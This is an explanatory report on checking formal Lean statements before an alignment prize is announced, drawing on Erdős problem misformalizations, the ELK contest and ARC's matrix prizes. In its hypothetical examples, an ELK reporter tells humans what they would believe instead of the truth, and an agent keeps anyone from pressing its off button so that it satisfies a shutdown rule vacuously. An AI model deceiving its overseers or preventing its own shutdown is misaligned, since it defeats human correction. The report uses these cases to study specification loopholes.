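# How to vet a formal problem statement before announcing an alignment prize

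## What a formal prize statement is and how it can fail

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some of its open questions are mathematical enough that a sponsor could offer money for an answer and use a computer program to determine the winner. Someone first has to rewrite the question in a formal language, a notation exact enough for software to check a proof step by step. The original question, in prose or ordinary mathematical writing, is the informal problem, and the rewritten version is the formal statement. The prize pays for a proof of the formal statement, even if that statement differs from the informal problem.

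No organizer of an alignment prize is known to have run a full set of checks on the formal statement before announcing the prize. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people have formalized well over a thousand open problems and AI systems have been trying to solve them since 2025. This evidence applies only partly to alignment, because a conjecture about whole numbers usually has one settled meaning, while two alignment researchers may mean different things by "an AI system that accepts correction".

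### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that first appeared in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted tool of its kind. Van Doorn's lecture slides, *The internals of Lean* (2024), distinguish proof assistants from automated theorem provers. A proof assistant checks a statement and proof written by the user, while an automated prover takes only the statement and tries to find a proof itself. AI systems now search for proofs as automated provers do, then pass what they find to Lean for checking.

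A prize file in Lean would begin with definitions of its terms, such as what counts as a graph or an agent. The theorem statement follows, making a single claim in those terms. The organiser writes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, after the statement, and an entrant has to replace it with a real proof. Much of the vocabulary comes from Mathlib, a large shared library of formalized mathematics, so the meaning of the claim also depends on definitions that the organiser did not write.

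Nobody has to read the proofs, which can run to thousands of lines. Lean converts each proof to a fully explicit form and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks every step against a fixed list of rules. *What is the kernel?* explains that readers can ignore bugs in the tools that found the proof, because only the kernel has to be correct. The kernel is also small enough for other developers to write their own version and check the same proof with it. Kernels do have bugs, and the *Lean 4.32.2* release notes (2026) in The Lean Language Reference report a fix for one that let malicious code pass off a fake proof of any statement as valid. Programmers can fix such bugs, but improving Lean won't correct a wrong problem statement.

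An accepted proof therefore establishes the statement as written, with its definitions as written. The check does not cover whether that statement is the problem people care about. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Even at the strictest level of checking it describes, intended for high-risk settings such as proof competitions with large rewards, users must still rule out human error in the theorem statement by other means.

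Such an error is usually called a misformalization, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) defines as a formal statement that does not capture the intended problem. The paper accompanies an open library, led by Google DeepMind, of about 7,500 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. It describes formalizing a problem correctly without also supplying a formal proof as notoriously difficult. An organiser offering a prize has no proof to supply, and an audit found at least 14 unfaithful statements even among 100 from the library that were not open problems.

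### An error in miniature

A residue class is the set of all integers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, called the modulus. For example, the class "1 mod 4" contains 1, 5, 9 and so on, as well as −3, −7 and so on. A covering system is a finite collection of residue classes that together contain every integer. The classes 0 mod 2, 0 mod 3, 1 mod 4, 5 mod 6 and 7 mod 12 form a covering system whose moduli are all different. Checking the numbers from 0 to 11 is enough to confirm this, because the pattern repeats every 12 integers.

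Four of those five moduli are even. Paul Erdős and John Selfridge asked whether all the moduli could be odd. The question is number 7 on the website that catalogues Erdős's problems. *Covering systems with odd moduli* (2021) calls it arguably the most famous open question about covering systems, and *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved research problems, still lists it as open.

The full question is whether residue classes with distinct odd moduli greater than 1 can cover the integers. Suppose a formalizer's draft left out "greater than 1". Every integer is divisible by 1, so the single class 0 mod 1 would cover them all. Its modulus is odd, and with only one modulus, no two can be equal. The draft statement would be true and have a very short proof.

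Lean will accept such a proof, and it should, since the proof is valid. A mathematician reading the draft could easily miss the gap, because nobody who understands the question would think of dividing by 1. A draft can omit the word "distinct" in a similar way. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which presents a benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures, describes problem 7 in one line as a covering system whose moduli are all "odd and greater than 1". That line is only a gloss on the Lean text, and it relies on the definition of "covering system" to require that the moduli differ. If a formalizer defined the term without that requirement, the problem would be trivial again, because 0 mod 3, 1 mod 3 and 2 mod 3 cover every integer.

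### Four ways the prize can end

When all goes well, an entrant submits an intended solution, which answers both the informal problem and the formal statement. The checker accepts it, and the sponsor pays for the result it wanted. Something close to this has already happened without a prize. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the library held Lean statements of two well-known open problems, the Jacobian conjecture and the Hopf problem, before anyone announced an answer to either. When the announcements came in 2026, formal proofs against those statements confirmed both. Because the statements came first, nobody could complain that they had been written to fit the solutions.

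An unintended solution satisfies the formal statement without solving the informal problem. If the checker accepts one, the sponsor spends the prize money without getting the problem solved, and entrants working on the real problem lose the reward that attracted them. In alignment the harm may be greater, because a developer could rely on a safety result that nobody has proved.

Erdős problem 124 received such a solution in November 2025, when the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, and it returned a Lean proof. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, and that no one noticed until Aristotle solved this weaker version "within hours". *Faults in Our Formal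 Benchmarking* (2026) counts the case as a misformalization, though on Tao's account the damaging error was in the original problem, not the Lean translation. The Lean version also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not need it. A careful comparison of the Lean text with the published problem would have caught this extra hypothesis but not the missing one, which was absent from the published problem too.

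The opposite failure harms the solver. One of the open problems listed by Ben Green, a mathematician at Oxford, concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. The question is whether some number in one set and some number in the other must add up to a composite number. Green meant this for all sufficiently large N, but a draft in the Formal Conjectures library stated it for every N from 1 upwards. The draft was false, because when N is 1, each set can contain only the number 1, and the only possible sum is 2, which is prime. Someone who answered Green's question would have had nothing the checker could accept. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even when the statement is sound, a correct argument may rely on standard results that Mathlib lacks, and the solver must then rebuild those in Lean before submitting anything.

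Some statements make a prize impossible to win, even with a trick. Another draft in the same library defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial such as x + 1 also has a coefficient for every higher power of x. These are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial fits the definition. If a prize asked for such a polynomial with some further property, all the entrants would waste their time. The prize would go unclaimed, and the sponsor might never learn why, because a problem that is merely hard can also go unsolved for years.

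The same faulty definition can make the prize trivial to win if it appears in a different part of the statement. If the task is to prove that all polynomials with odd coefficients have some property, the claim is vacuously true, because no polynomial meets the definition. Alignment statements can fail this way too. For example, a rule about what an AI system does after someone presses its off button is vacuously true of a system that makes sure nobody ever presses it.

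The prize rules also affect who loses out when the formal statement is wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark accepts a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. They note that neither proof exists if the conjecture is independent of Lean's axioms. Under that rule, the first person to try N = 1 in the draft of Green's problem would have won the prize. An organiser who pays for disproofs is less likely to offer an impossible prize but more likely to pay for a trivial solution.

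Sometimes only the person who wrote a problem can say whether a solution is the kind they intended. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Its official prose text allows four kinds of answer. Two of them let an outside force push the fluid, an approach that most mathematicians ignore, according to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that used this approach, together with a Lean formalization. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official text, said he was "thrilled" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. He had included the forced versions himself, so allowing them was not a misformalization. But the public learned his opinion of that approach only after someone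 had used it, and another poser might have been dismayed.

### Why the checks come before the announcement

Any change to the statement after the prize is announced affects particular people. An entrant who has proved the announced statement can correctly say that the organiser promised to pay for exactly that. Tightening the statement then takes the prize money away from that entrant, and even an honest correction looks like changing the rules after the fact. Loosening a statement that nobody could satisfy is unfair to those who studied the old version and gave up.

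Benchmark maintainers can correct flawed problems more easily than prize organisers can. The Formal Conjectures maintainers never alter a released snapshot and put corrections into the next version. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains several mathematics benchmarks, removed two problems from one of its collections in July 2026 because the answer-checking programs would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. Removing a problem leaves a benchmark with one fewer data point, but a prize organiser who did the same would be withdrawing an offer on which people had already spent months.

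A prize sponsor who gives experts a broad right to overrule the checker loses much of the benefit of a formal statement, so expert review of accepted proofs should not replace vetting the statement beforehand. The Formal Conjectures maintainers do inspect by hand every claimed result on an open conjecture, in case the proof has settled the wrong statement. Adamczewski and Bloom describe full human judging in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems. Thirty referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and their verdicts were more nuanced than a machine's but also more subjective. A sponsor willing to do this for every entry may not need a formal statement.

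Confusion about a formal statement also arises quickly. On November 30, 2025, within an hour of Nguyễn (2025) opening a discussion among Lean users titled *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. By then the claimed solution was already circulating on social media. If prize money had been attached, an organiser and a claimant would have been having that conversation.

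AI provers leave little time to find a defect after publication. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom had chosen for difficulty, including one that Erdős had posed in 1931. Its successful runs ranged from 5 hours and $47 to 84 hours and $1,384. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, all of them open that August, according to the tally in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). These were real research problems, so a prover would probably exploit a gap as simple as the missing "greater than 1" within an afternoon. The other 51 remained unsolved, so a hard problem with a sound statement can survive this kind of attack, at least for a while.

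An organiser would therefore work through these steps in order, going back to the start of the list whenever one of them forces a substantial change to the text:

1. Ask the posers, the researchers who posed the problem, whether the draft captures what they meant.
2. Run the draft against test cases, examples of intended and unintended solutions with agreed verdicts.
3. Have other formalizers write their own versions without seeing the draft, and compare the results.
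4. Set automated provers to look for cheap proofs and disproofs.
5. Pay outsiders who can show a misformalization.
6. Fix the exact text, the software versions and the rules for defects that turn up late.
7. Decide whether to announce the prize, revise the statement or drop it.

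## What alignment prizes have asked for so far

Sponsors have run open contests for alignment research since at least 2017, and human judges have usually picked the winners. An early one, the AI Alignment Prize, ran until 2019. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and had 6, 5, 2 and 4 winners, according to LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Judging took a lot of the organisers' time, and the prize lacked prestige.

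Later contests had narrower questions, and one had two in mathematical form. No alignment prize up to October 2026 appears to have used a Lean statement, so these contests can't show how well a formal target works in alignment. They do show where organisers had trouble saying what they would pay for.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had set out a few weeks before. Its example is an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. If a sequence let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast would look fine. Yet the predictor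 could hardly forecast that picture without some internal trace of the theft. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training the model to report what it has worked out, including events the camera misses.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The direct translator translates the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too good for people to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most.

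The people who posed the problem named and described an unintended solution, the human simulator, before they offered any money. They also said that a bad answer counts against a proposal only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it has the information to know better, so borderline cases don't count. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, still uses the distinction.

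Entrants could win without solving the whole problem. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, even if a new one could defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy ARC had not considered, if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

ARC could make the requirements stricter while the contest was running. If several people sent in similar ideas, it could publish the idea with a counterexample, which every later entry also had to overcome. It also kept the awards at its own discretion and said that the rules weren't fully precise. These terms are workable when the sponsor's staff read every entry and answer questions by email, but they would be hard to defend in a prize where a checker is supposed to decide who has won.

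The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest, none of which won the $50,000 prize. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000.

Several families of entries failed because a modified human simulator could get past them. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary with what really happened, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a story that fits the video. Its answers then vary without being more honest. Another was to look for signs that a reporter contains a model of human beliefs, but a scrambled human simulator would show no such signs. Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise reporters whose answers jump when the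 world has barely changed. ARC could not find a definition of "barely changed" under which the direct translator reliably scored better. A formal statement that excluded only the original human simulator would have allowed the modified ones.

Even a definite test, whether defeating an entry required a new counterexample, left room for argument. Some entries limited how much of the predictor the reporter could look at. ARC defeated one version with a counterexample that had the same structure as an old one but was technically different, and it called the case for a prize ambiguous. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest, and it did not plan to correct any mistakes.

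### Contests with a panel of judges

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 across two contests. The first contest's question was "How can we prevent or detect goal misgeneralization?" Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second contest was about the shutdown problem, which is roughly how to build an advanced AI system that lets people turn it off. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $75,000 for this second contest and described it as a call for ideas on how to design or train AI systems to avoid the problem. The organisers received 118 submissions, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* reports seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honorary mentions of $1,000.

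Neither question defines a finished answer, so there was no exact statement that could have been wrong. The judges were Richard Ngo, Lauro Langosco, Nate Soares and John Wentworth. Langosco and Soares were lead authors on the papers behind the two contests, so they were posers in this report's sense and were judging entrants' progress on problems they had posed themselves.

ALTER, a research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda submitted before October 1, 2023. The agenda is a programme for building a mathematical theory of learning agents. ALTER listed eight eligible topics, such as reinforcement learning in environments where some actions are irreversible. An entry needed a new theorem that was relevant and difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". ALTER gave four examples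 of earlier results that would have met the standard. Judges would score each of three finalists from 0 to 4, and the winner needed at least 12 points out of 16.

A proof assistant could have confirmed that a submitted theorem was true, but not that it was relevant or that a definition was natural. A prize for proving a fixed Lean statement also has no obvious way to reward a new definition, because the organiser has to write the definitions before anyone enters. Alignment still lacks agreed definitions, so such a prize excludes some of the work a sponsor might most want to pay for.

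### The matrix completion prizes

ARC came closest to a formal target in May 2023, with two questions about matrices. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv is never negative for any real vector v, or equivalently if M has no negative eigenvalues. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either question:

- Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time Õ(nm) whether some choice of the missing entries makes the matrix positive semidefinite?
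- Given an n × n matrix A and a set of m entries of AAᵀ, where m is at least proportional to n, can an algorithm find in time Õ(nm) a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with AAᵀ in those entries?

Õ(nm) means time proportional to nm, ignoring factors that grow only as powers of logarithms. Those factors could depend on n, the largest entry and the precision ε. An algorithm could treat a matrix as positive semidefinite if no eigenvalue was below −ε. The second question always has an answer, because AAᵀ qualifies. The difficulty is finding one fast enough. Computing one entry of AAᵀ takes about n steps, so there is time to compute only about m of the n² entries. ARC would also pay for a proof that no fast enough algorithm exists, under any hardness assumption already in the literature.

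The first question in *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, which Paul Christiano posted on LessWrong (paulfchristiano, 2023), needed a correction because it omitted the words "including the diagonal". A reader asked in the comments whether solvers could assume they knew the diagonal anyway, and Christiano replied that they could. A solver could make any missing diagonal entry infinitely large, which would remove its row and column from the problem.

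Another reader answered with this matrix:

| | |
|---|---|
| ? | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

Removing the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is positive semidefinite. But the full matrix has determinant −1 whatever number replaces the question mark, and a positive semidefinite matrix can't have a negative determinant. The organiser suggested a fix for diagonals containing a zero. Jacob Hilton then found a 3 × 3 example without any zeros, although he thought the tolerance ε would handle it. The organiser ended the discussion by changing the problem statement to assume that the diagonal is known. No one lost a prize because of the change, since no one ever submitted a complete solution.

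The first question would be trivial if the solver could choose every diagonal entry, because large enough diagonal entries make the matrix positive semidefinite whatever the other given entries are. One commenter spent a couple of hours on the second question and solved the case where no diagonal entry has to be correct. For each requested entry, the method builds a small positive semidefinite matrix from that entry and the two diagonal entries in its row and column, then adds all these matrices together. The sum is positive semidefinite, and only its diagonal is wrong. This did not win because ARC had already said that an algorithm must handle any choice of entries. If the problem statement had required only off-diagonal entries to be correct, the method would have earned $5,000.

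The precision requirement caused more lasting trouble. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos argued that known methods were either too slow or not precise enough. Repeatedly multiplying a mostly empty matrix by a vector is fast per step, but the number of steps grows as a power of 1/ε. Repeated squaring needs far fewer steps, but each one multiplies full matrices, which takes too long. They presented this as a reason for doubt, not a proof. The organiser later wrote that he strongly suspected the first question was unsolvable as stated, and offered to reward a weaker result whose running time grew in proportion to 1/ε. He also advised people not to start work on it.

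The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Matrix completion prize results* reports three partial awards of $500, one of them to Bagchi and Stavrianos. ARC still thought that an algorithm whose running time grew as a power of 1/ε might exist, though finding one looked challenging. In January 2024, after the contest had closed, Angell presented such algorithms in *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems*. They do not answer the original questions, which allowed the precision to add only logarithmic factors to the running time.

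ARC originally wanted a way to estimate quantities such as vᵀAAᵀv that would give a non-negative estimate for every v. After the contest, it expected this to be too hard to compute and planned to require a non-negative estimate only for a particular v that came with its own proof. From the contest itself, ARC mainly learned that the two problems are hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution.

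The questions were mathematical, but people at ARC still had to read the answers. They asked for solutions about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, and warned that they might apply a higher standard if they received more than five incorrect ones. A Lean version would have spared them this reading but taken more work to write. It would have had to define one step of computation, which at least one commenter had interpreted using his own assumption, and list the acceptable hardness assumptions instead of referring to "the literature".

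### Judges or exact statements

People who want exact targets often point to the Millennium Prizes, such as the one for the Navier–Stokes problem. They worry that an open-ended alignment prize would attract hundreds of people convinced they had solved alignment, with no way to settle whether they had. An entrant and a judge who disagreed about whether a proposal would work could each put the burden of proof on the other, and neither could test the proposal on an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

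Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, considered in 2022 whether someone should offer tens of millions of dollars or more for alignment solutions. Its investigator credited Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, with the point that approval from "these five alignment researchers" would not persuade outsiders to invest their time. The investigator recommended challenges close to engineering, where it is clear whether an answer worked, and advised against a huge prize for theory or philosophy. This was the opinion of a self-described junior generalist after about 16 hours of work. The advice is also hard to apply to formal prizes, because a theorem that Lean can check is theory but has an unusually clear test of success.

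The same investigation found no agreement among alignment researchers about which questions matter most. It proposed that a prize question should have near-consensus support from these researchers, be well received by the people expected to enter, and undergo a hostile review by someone sceptical of such prizes.

The AI Alignment Awards organisers agreed that precise grading criteria were preferable, other things being equal, but they chose judges because they thought that goal misgeneralization, the shutdown problem and many other central problems were not yet specified well enough. Some supporters of panels would let a majority of the judges decide, with no appeal, provided that the judges were available beforehand to say what they would count as progress. But the verdict could depend heavily on who was on the panel. For example, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known alignment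 researchers, argued at length over whether one of Christiano's proposals was promising and never agreed.

Critics of the AI Alignment Awards worried mainly about appearances. They expected established machine learning researchers to be suspicious of large sums awarded on subjective criteria by judges from a small circle, even if the decisions were fair. One critic skimmed the four judges' publication records and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. The organisers replied that the judges were some of the few people who had thought hard about the two problems, and that several machine learning researchers had seen the plan before launch and had not called it very strange. Neither side had surveyed the outsiders whose reactions they were predicting.

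I think the critics have a point, but an exact statement only partly answers it. The same small circle would probably write the statement, and its members' opinions would shape every definition. But an outsider can read the statement before starting work and object to it without any standing in the field, as the reader with the 2 × 2 matrix did.

Panels can also serve purposes that a checker can't. ALTER's organiser said the main reason for the prize was to find researchers to hire, and ARC wanted to help more people understand ELK well enough to contribute. Both could reward a promising idea even if it solved nothing. An organiser who replaces the judges with a Lean statement can't do that, and needs to be much surer that a proof of the statement is worth the prize money.

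## The errors to look for and how common they are

The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures library have corrected 291 misformalizations in its Lean statements. *Formal Conjectures* sorts these into three levels by where the error began.

Of the corrections, 252 are at the translation level, where the informal problem was accurate and explicit but the formalizer got it wrong. Another 23 are at the underspecified level, where the informal problem was accurate but left out details that its readers were expected to fill in. At the source level there are 16, where the text the formalizer worked from did not express what was meant.

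The levels divide into six types, which an organiser can use as a checklist:

| Type and level | Cases | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic (translation) | 9 | Display the statement with all its brackets. Make Lean reject undeclared variables. |
| Semantic (translation) | 103 | Try 0, 1 and the empty set. Look up every library definition the statement uses. |
| Misrepresentation (translation) | 140 | Tick off each condition in the informal problem. Check the order of "for every" and "there is". |
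| Implicit conventions (underspecified) | 23 | Ask which cases a specialist would dismiss as silly. |
| Reporting (source) | 15 | Compare the wording with the earliest publication. |
| Mathematical (source) | 1 | Ask the posers whether the literal question is the one they meant. |

If a formalizer mistypes the name of a variable, Lean may not report an error, because a feature called auto-implicit may create a new variable under the mistyped name. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends turning this feature off, which takes one line of code.

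An error can fit more than one type. The source for Erdős problem 128 omitted "induced" from "induced subgraph", which makes the problem trivial. *Formal Conjectures* classifies this as an implicit convention but notes that it could also be a reporting error, because a 1993 paper by Erdős includes "induced". The same draft also had a misplaced quantifier.

### Five corrections in plain language

Erdős problem 1054 defines f(n) as the smallest number m whose divisors, added in order from 1 upwards, reach exactly n. For example, f(4) is 3, because the divisors of 3 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. Erdős asked whether f(n)/n gets arbitrarily large (in symbols, whether limsup f(n)/n = ∞). The draft put "= ∞" inside the brackets with the ratio, which changed the claim to "f(n)/n is infinite for infinitely many n". Every f(n) is finite, so the ratio is never infinite and the draft was false whatever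 the answer to Erdős's question. The maintainers fixed it by moving one bracket.

The draft definition of polynomials with odd coefficients contained a semantic error that made it impossible for any polynomial to qualify. The corrected definition requires only the coefficients up to the polynomial's degree, its highest power of x, to be odd. For example, x + 1 qualifies because both of its coefficients are 1.

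A definition of polynomial growth had a less obvious semantic error, caused by zero. Someone who starts at 0 on the number line and takes up to n steps of length 1, each in either direction, can reach 2n + 1 different numbers. A group, such as the integers, has polynomial growth if the number of elements reachable within n steps is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The integers qualify because 2n + 1 is at most 3n whenever n is 1 or more.

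The draft also required the bound to hold at n = 0, when the walker has reached one number, its starting point, but the bound is 3 × 0 = 0. Taking d = 0 avoids this, because Lean sets 0⁰ to 1, but the bound is then a constant, which only a finite group can satisfy. So no infinite group had polynomial growth under the draft definition. A conjecture about all infinite groups of polynomial growth would have been vacuously true, and a prize for proving it would have gone to the first person to notice the error. The corrected definition requires the bound only for n > 0.

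The draft formal statement of Erdős problem 274 was wrong because it used Mathlib's general definition of a partition. The problem is whether a group can be divided exactly into two or more pieces of different sizes, where each piece is a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside it). For subgroups, Mathlib's definition requires the pieces to generate the whole group when combined, which is easier than covering it. For example, every integer is the sum of an even number and a multiple of 3, but 1 is neither even nor a multiple of 3. The maintainers wrote a new definition that requires the pieces to cover the group.

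The misrepresentation in Erdős problem 944 concerned a quantifier. The problem asks whether certain graphs exist, where a graph is a set of points with links between some of them. One requirement is that at least four colours are needed to give linked points different colours. Anyone looking for such a graph should be free to choose the points, but the draft fixed them before the words "there is a graph", so it was true only if a suitable graph exists on every set of points. It was therefore false, because a single point needs only one colour, and someone who had built a graph of the kind Erdős wanted could not have used it to prove the draft.

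### Which way an error pushes the prize

Leaving out a restriction on what the entrant must produce makes a prize easier to win. In the covering-system example, the missing restriction was that the moduli had to be greater than 1. Leaving out something the entrant may assume makes the prize harder to win, and possibly impossible. The formal version of Green's question, for instance, left out the assumption that N is large. An organiser can label each condition in the informal problem as a requirement or an assumption, then check that it has the same role in the Lean text.

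Even experts who are looking for errors can misjudge their effects. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists missing hypotheses among the errors that make a statement weaker and easier to prove. Omitting a requirement does this, but omitting an assumption does not. One of the paper's examples is a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the words "finite dimensional", which the paper calls essential to the result. But the result holds in any dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, so the omission only made the theorem more general.

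Contradictory assumptions are the worst case for a sponsor, because an entrant can prove any conclusion from them. CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, once had a statement meant to say that N was the smallest period of a repeating pattern. It assumed that no number below N was a period. But shifting a pattern by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counted as a period and the assumption could never hold.

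Impossible statements are harder to notice because a prize's sponsor would probably blame the lack of a proof on the difficulty of the mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* tested two AI provers on 20 statements that were unprovable because of machine-confirmed defects, and neither solved any. After the statements were corrected by hand, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

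### How many errors survive review

The 291 corrections do not give an error rate. Dividing them by the library's 7,559 statements gives just under 4 percent, but that counts only the errors someone has found and fixed. A better estimate comes from the audit in *Formal Conjectures*, which covered 100 statements from the library's first frozen release. It combined fixes already made in the library with further checks by people and language models, and identified 14 unfaithful statements:

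- Seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were valid and at least as hard.
- Four were unprovable as stated.
- Three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial shortcut.

If each of the 100 statements had carried a prize, seven sponsors would have paid for a theorem slightly different from the one they wanted, though some might have accepted it. Four prizes would have been impossible to win, except perhaps with a disproof. Up to three sponsors would have paid for less than they asked for, including one or two who would have received almost nothing.

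People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to the library, but their review still left at least 14 errors in the 100 statements audited. Because the sample is small, the library's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 percent, even if the audit caught every error in the sample.

The audit is also an imperfect guide to prize problems because its sample excluded open conjectures. Half of the sample was solved research problems, and the rest was textbook exercises, basic facts about definitions and simple tests. Nearly all the tests in the library have proofs, so those are not impossible. If all 14 errors were among the 50 research problems, the error rate there would be 28 percent. But a sponsor can examine one statement far more closely than volunteers can examine thousands.

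*Formal Conjectures* calls its 14 percent a lower bound. In one batch reported in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a majority of human reviewers judged 47 of 59 Lean formalizations faithful, and some of the others had not compiled. Two AI judges and two of the three reviewers accepted a statement about infinite sums that later turned out to be wrong. It used Mathlib's `HasSum`, which for real numbers requires the terms to give the same total in any order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … has a sum in the usual order, but reordering its terms can change the total. The Lean version excluded such series, although the source allowed them.

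The distribution of the six types has a similar bias. Automated provers are good at finding claims that fail at 0, but finding a mistake in the original question may take someone who knows what its author intended. The 291 include only one mathematical error, perhaps because such errors are rare or perhaps because the library's checks seldom catch them.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks of about 10,000 statements in five benchmarks. Many were only warnings, such as a division with no visible guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. Machine checks confirmed 398 defects. The collection includes several versions of the same benchmarks, so one mistake can count more than once, and the paper warns against reading the totals as error rates.

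### Why alignment statements may differ

All of these counts come from mathematics, mostly from fields where Mathlib already defines the main terms. Many people have used its definition of a polynomial and would probably have noticed an error. Mathlib has no standard definition of an agent, a goal or human oversight, so a prize on one of these would depend on definitions written for it. *FormalRx* (2026) classifies formalization errors and puts defects in helper definitions outside the main statement in a separate class. An organiser should check the helper definitions as carefully as the theorem.

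The informal problems also contain ambiguous wording. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases a well-known set of conditions for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. One condition is that the agent "willingly shuts down" when someone presses the shutdown button. A formalizer has to decide whether "willingly" adds anything to "shuts down". Another condition is headed "No shutdown–prevention incentives", but its text forbids the agent to stop people from pressing the button. An agent could have an incentive to stop them and never act on it, so the heading and the text lead to different Lean statements.

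Researchers have formalized these ideas in more than one way. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a variant of corrigibility called shutdown instructability and compare it with two related concepts, non-obstruction and shutdown alignment. They describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without "inappropriately influencing" that person, and someone has to define what counts as inappropriate. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) defines an AI system with aligned preferences in Lean, and one part of the definition has the comment "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". Lean ignores comments, so the guarantee depends only on which outcomes the code counts as catastrophic.

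Implicit conventions made up only 8 percent of the corrections in Formal Conjectures but may cause a larger share of the errors in alignment statements. This is an inference from the vocabulary, and nobody appears to have measured it. It could be wrong, because alignment researchers may spell out more when they can't rely on shared conventions. Most are also available to answer questions, unlike Erdős, who died in 1996.

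*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) suggests a useful way to record such cases. Its instructions for judging a Lean formalization include the verdict "not decidable", which applies when the source has several reasonable readings and only some of them match the Lean text. A reviewer who gives this verdict must point to the unresolved phrase. For a prize, that phrase would go back to the posers, so the formalizer doesn't have to choose a reading alone.

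Lean defines division by zero as 0, which can reintroduce the loophole of the off button that nobody ever presses. Suppose a statement allows an agent to ignore at most 1 percent of the shutdown requests it receives. If the agent prevents anyone from making a request, the share it ignores is 0 divided by 0, which Lean evaluates as 0, so the agent meets the requirement.

Software specifications may be closer to alignment statements than number theory is, since they too describe how a system should behave. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that its output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The paper's benchmark includes 182 faulty pairs of a written requirement and a specification in Dafny, a language for verified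 programs. In every pair the code passes verification, but the benchmark's design requires this, so the count doesn't measure how often such faults occur in practice. An alignment statement that lists only what an agent must not do has the same weakness if an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

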